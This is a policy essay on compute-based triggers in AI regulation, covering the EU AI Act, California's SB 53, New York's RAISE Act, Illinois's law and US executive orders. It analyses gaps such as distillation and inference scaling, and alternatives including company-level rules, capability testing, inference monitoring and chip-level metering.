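The EU's AI Act has two triggers. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027, according to the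 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it mostly has to document what it changed.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), combines a compute test with a revenue test. Anyone who trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500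 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report regularly on risks from using its models internally.

New York's RAISE Act originally used other tests. Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), and the new text copies California's definitions almost word for word (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a similar law that uses the same revenue test (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) and adds independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

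| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic-risk duties | In force |
| EU rule for modified models | A third of the original model's training compute | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
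| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | "Frontier models"; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Classified capability benchmarks | Voluntary |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |

The federal government has no binding trigger. President Trump's order of June 2026 asks companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), but the order gives them no power to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Congress might replace the state laws. A bipartisan draft from June would override them for three years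 (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework.

The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models, which no current rule replaces. The largest version of Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9.3 trillion training tokens, took roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have exceeded that threshold, while ESM-2 and the first Evo would not have. None of the three generates ordinary language, so none meets the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model, and each used less than one-fortieth of the training compute needed to trigger the state laws.

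### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that governments should use compute thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then base decisions about safeguards on later tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the same case at greater length. A developer decides how large a model will be and how much data to train it on before training starts, so it can use the 6ND rule to work out whether it will have duties, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. Developers can't test capabilities until they have a model.

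Thresholds also spare small developers because large runs are expensive. If a chip costs $2 per hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. Few universities or start-ups will spend that much without planning to.

The article adds a precautionary reason. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps only reflect how the tests are scored. But if evaluators can miss a new ability, an unusually large training run is a good reason to examine the model more closely.

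The AI researcher Sara Hooker objects that risk does not rise steadily with training compute, and that much of what a model can do depends on how people use it after training (summarised in Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Mertens and colleagues found that one of a company's models can use its compute 41 times as efficiently as another, which supports her view. With a spread that wide, no compute threshold will sort models by capability with any precision.

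Defenders of thresholds reply that a filter only has to select which developers to examine, not measure risk. This partly answers the objection. Selecting a harmless model only causes some unnecessary paperwork and testing, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody runs the tests that could reveal the mistake. The argument for thresholds therefore depends on which models they miss.

### Four test cases

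| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | EU | California, and New York from January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large run by a company with revenue above $500 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | Systemic-risk duties | All duties |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties at most | None |
| Qwen student with 32 billion parameters, distilled from R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴, plus 7.7 × 10²⁰ for distillation | No new duties for the distiller | None |
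| Modest model that makes 1,000 attempts at each task | 10²⁴ | Basic duties | None |

Every threshold catches the large run, but the penalties vary. A large developer that breaks New York's law risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

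The state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But both California and New York list the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft that hasn't yet harmed anyone apparently has no duty to report it under that heading.

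The revenue test could also mean that a serious contender faces fewer requirements. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025. If its investors paid for a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would have to publish the short report but not a safety framework.

Even a leading model can fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below California's. OpenAI would probably still have qualified as a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but SB 53 requires reports only for individual models above 10²⁶.

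DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest miss. It matched o1 on benchmarks, yet Epoch AI's estimates put o1 above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and R1 well below it. At most, DeepSeek has the Act's basic duties, in their lighter form for open models. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, but an official has to notice the model first, and R1's weights were public from the day of its release.

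The 6ND rule gives an estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training DeepSeek's larger V4 model, 3% under the EU threshold. The Act also counts compute used for post-training and synthetic data, which could easily put the model over, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

DeepSeek would have become responsible for the Qwen model it modified through distillation if it had used more than a third of the original model's training compute, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used about 1/1,500 of that amount.

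New York's original RAISE Act covered a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the general threshold. The amended act has no such clause. The clause would not have covered this student, because the distillation cost only about $1,100, but it could have covered a well-funded follower that distilled a large model. The federal bills on distillation would punish unauthorised copying but would not set safety duties for the student.

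Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters solves a difficult problem once in 200 attempts. If the attempts are independent and a computer can check the answers, 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one solution. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or four and a half hours on one H100 at the training rate. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the model, so if a law added inference to the training total, the total would barely change.

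### Four ways to stay below the threshold

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, list four ways for a developer to get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold. It can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a trained model and continue training it, or use much more inference compute than would normally be efficient.

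Current laws partly deal with the first three. California and New York count the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU counts everything a developer does before release to make the model more capable, including generating synthetic data.

But the rules work less well when several companies contribute to the same model. The state laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. On a plain reading, a company that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it with a little compute falls outside the definition. If the EU's one-third rule compares each modification with the version just before it, three companies could each add 30% in turn, more than doubling the compute, without any of them taking on a developer's duties.

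Some kinds of compute are also easy to leave out. Epoch AI, in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy team, notes that rules typically count the compute used to train a student model but not the compute used to train its teacher. They also omit reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Counting all of this compute would not fully solve the problem, because reasoning training achieves more per operation than pre-training, and nobody knows how much more weight to give it.

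The fourth gap remains open. In September 2026, Ansari compared the AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches duties to inference. The comparison leaves out the American states, whose compute tests also count only training. Ansari's finding is slightly too strong if it means that the law ignores how developers run their models. California, for example, requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use. But that duty applies only to companies that have already crossed the training threshold, so it doesn't cover a small model that someone runs at great length.

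### Should thresholds rise or fall?

Alexander Erben and others have proposed raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because ordinary models now use as much compute as the largest once did (cited in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But training a model to a given capability now takes less compute, which is an argument for lowering the threshold.

Both arguments are sound, but they serve different purposes, and a single threshold can't serve both. A threshold meant to find the leading developers has to rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to find everyone who can build a particular dangerous capability has to fall as methods improve. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, then after two years the first threshold should have risen from 10²⁵ to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the second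 should have fallen from 10²⁵ to about 10²⁴.

Legislators have at least made the thresholds easier to change. The Commission can update the EU threshold without new legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must also consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using broad capability tests to decide when to adjust a threshold. If a new model needed only a tenth of the compute to match an older one, officials would have a reason to lower the threshold. That would work for a threshold aimed at followers, but it would also cover many more developers with no interest in dangerous uses.

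### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate the company instead of the model, using a test such as its annual spending on AI research and development. Duties would apply before any training run and continue when the company distilled a smaller model or ran a model for longer. Officials would not need to decide which operations count as training. The approach also fits the evidence on what makes a frontier developer, since final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024.

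Company-size tests can miss small but capable developers. A threshold of $1 billion in annual spending on research and training compute would have covered OpenAI, which spent $5 billion in 2024, but not Z.ai at $216 million or MiniMax at $141 million. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The company test in the three state laws measures revenue, so it would also miss a laboratory that spends billions of its investors' money on AI but has no revenue.

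Spending is probably the best single trigger for duties that apply to a whole organisation, such as security, whistleblowing and the internal use of unreleased models, but it will miss developers that follow the leaders at lower expense.

### Testing the model

A trigger could instead depend on whether a model passes a test of dangerous capability. This measures what governments care about, and it would treat R1 and o1 alike. The June order moves in this direction. *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the order creates classified benchmarks for advanced models. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the benchmarks, but also for outsiders to judge their quality. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it.

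A capability trigger acts late because by the time officials have a test result, the weights exist and somebody could already have stolen them. Developers can gain some time by testing partly trained versions. A test result is also only a lower bound on what a model can do, and testers will underrate a model if they don't give it enough time or the best available tools. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which performed significantly better with tools, without any extra training.

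Testers also find only the dangers they think to look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute as the main trigger for this reason, and because a compute trigger applies before a potentially uncontrollable capability appears.

Governments also have to choose which models to test, since they can't run expert biological and cyber evaluations on all of the more than three million hosted on Hugging Face. Officials could start with models above a compute threshold, then add models below it that score near the frontier on cheap public benchmarks. R1 would have qualified through its benchmark scores. Testers would still get an open model on the same day as the public unless its developer submitted it earlier.

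SB 53 already combines the two approaches in a weak form. It uses compute and revenue to determine which companies need a safety framework, and each company then sets its own thresholds for dangerous capability. This lets the rules adapt quickly, but a company with lenient thresholds can comply without doing much.

### Watching how people run models

An inference trigger would measure how much compute a customer uses to run models, and perhaps what they use it for. It would apply when a model is run, no matter who trained it. Companies that rent out chips or sell access to models would handle most of the enforcement by checking customers' identities, keeping records and cutting off those who break the rules.

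Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 have a technical basis already in commercial use. The ratings are one person's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. More importantly, the tools work only when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill and resources. Ansari considers none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Most also fail on downloaded models run on private hardware.

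It is also hard to choose the amount of use that should trigger a duty. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. A hundred office workers using a million tokens each would reach that total in a day. A threshold low enough to catch one attacker would therefore cover many ordinary businesses, and officials would have to look at customers' requests to distinguish the attacker from the businesses. That intrudes on privacy far more than inspecting a training run. A high threshold makes more sense, as a way to spot mass attacks or large-scale automated research.

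### Metering the chips

All these compute rules rely heavily on developers' own reports. Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to verify a developer's training figures or to find undeclared runs. Monitoring in data centres or in the chips could provide one.

The simplest way to monitor computing use is through records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer rents and for how long. The 2023 US executive order similarly required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. One set of classifiers did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who try to disguise their work. Neither method covers companies that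 own their chips and don't cooperate, and a customer can split a job among several providers.

A meter inside the chip would be harder to avoid. In one design, small circuits hold an allowance of computation that the chip uses up as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops unless its owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand such circuits, each with up to 40,000 transistors, would take up about half a per cent of an H100. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose such caps to halt training runs that exceed an agreed limit. H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

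No secure version of the meter exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035. Chips sold before the meter was developed would not have one.

Even if the compute needed for a given capability falls only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10²³ by mid-2032, which a hundred H100s could supply in ten weeks. Measuring compute could still help verify a treaty between countries with large clusters, or confirm which company is training the biggest model. But a compute limit low enough to catch developers who reach the same capability later would also stop a great deal of ordinary work.
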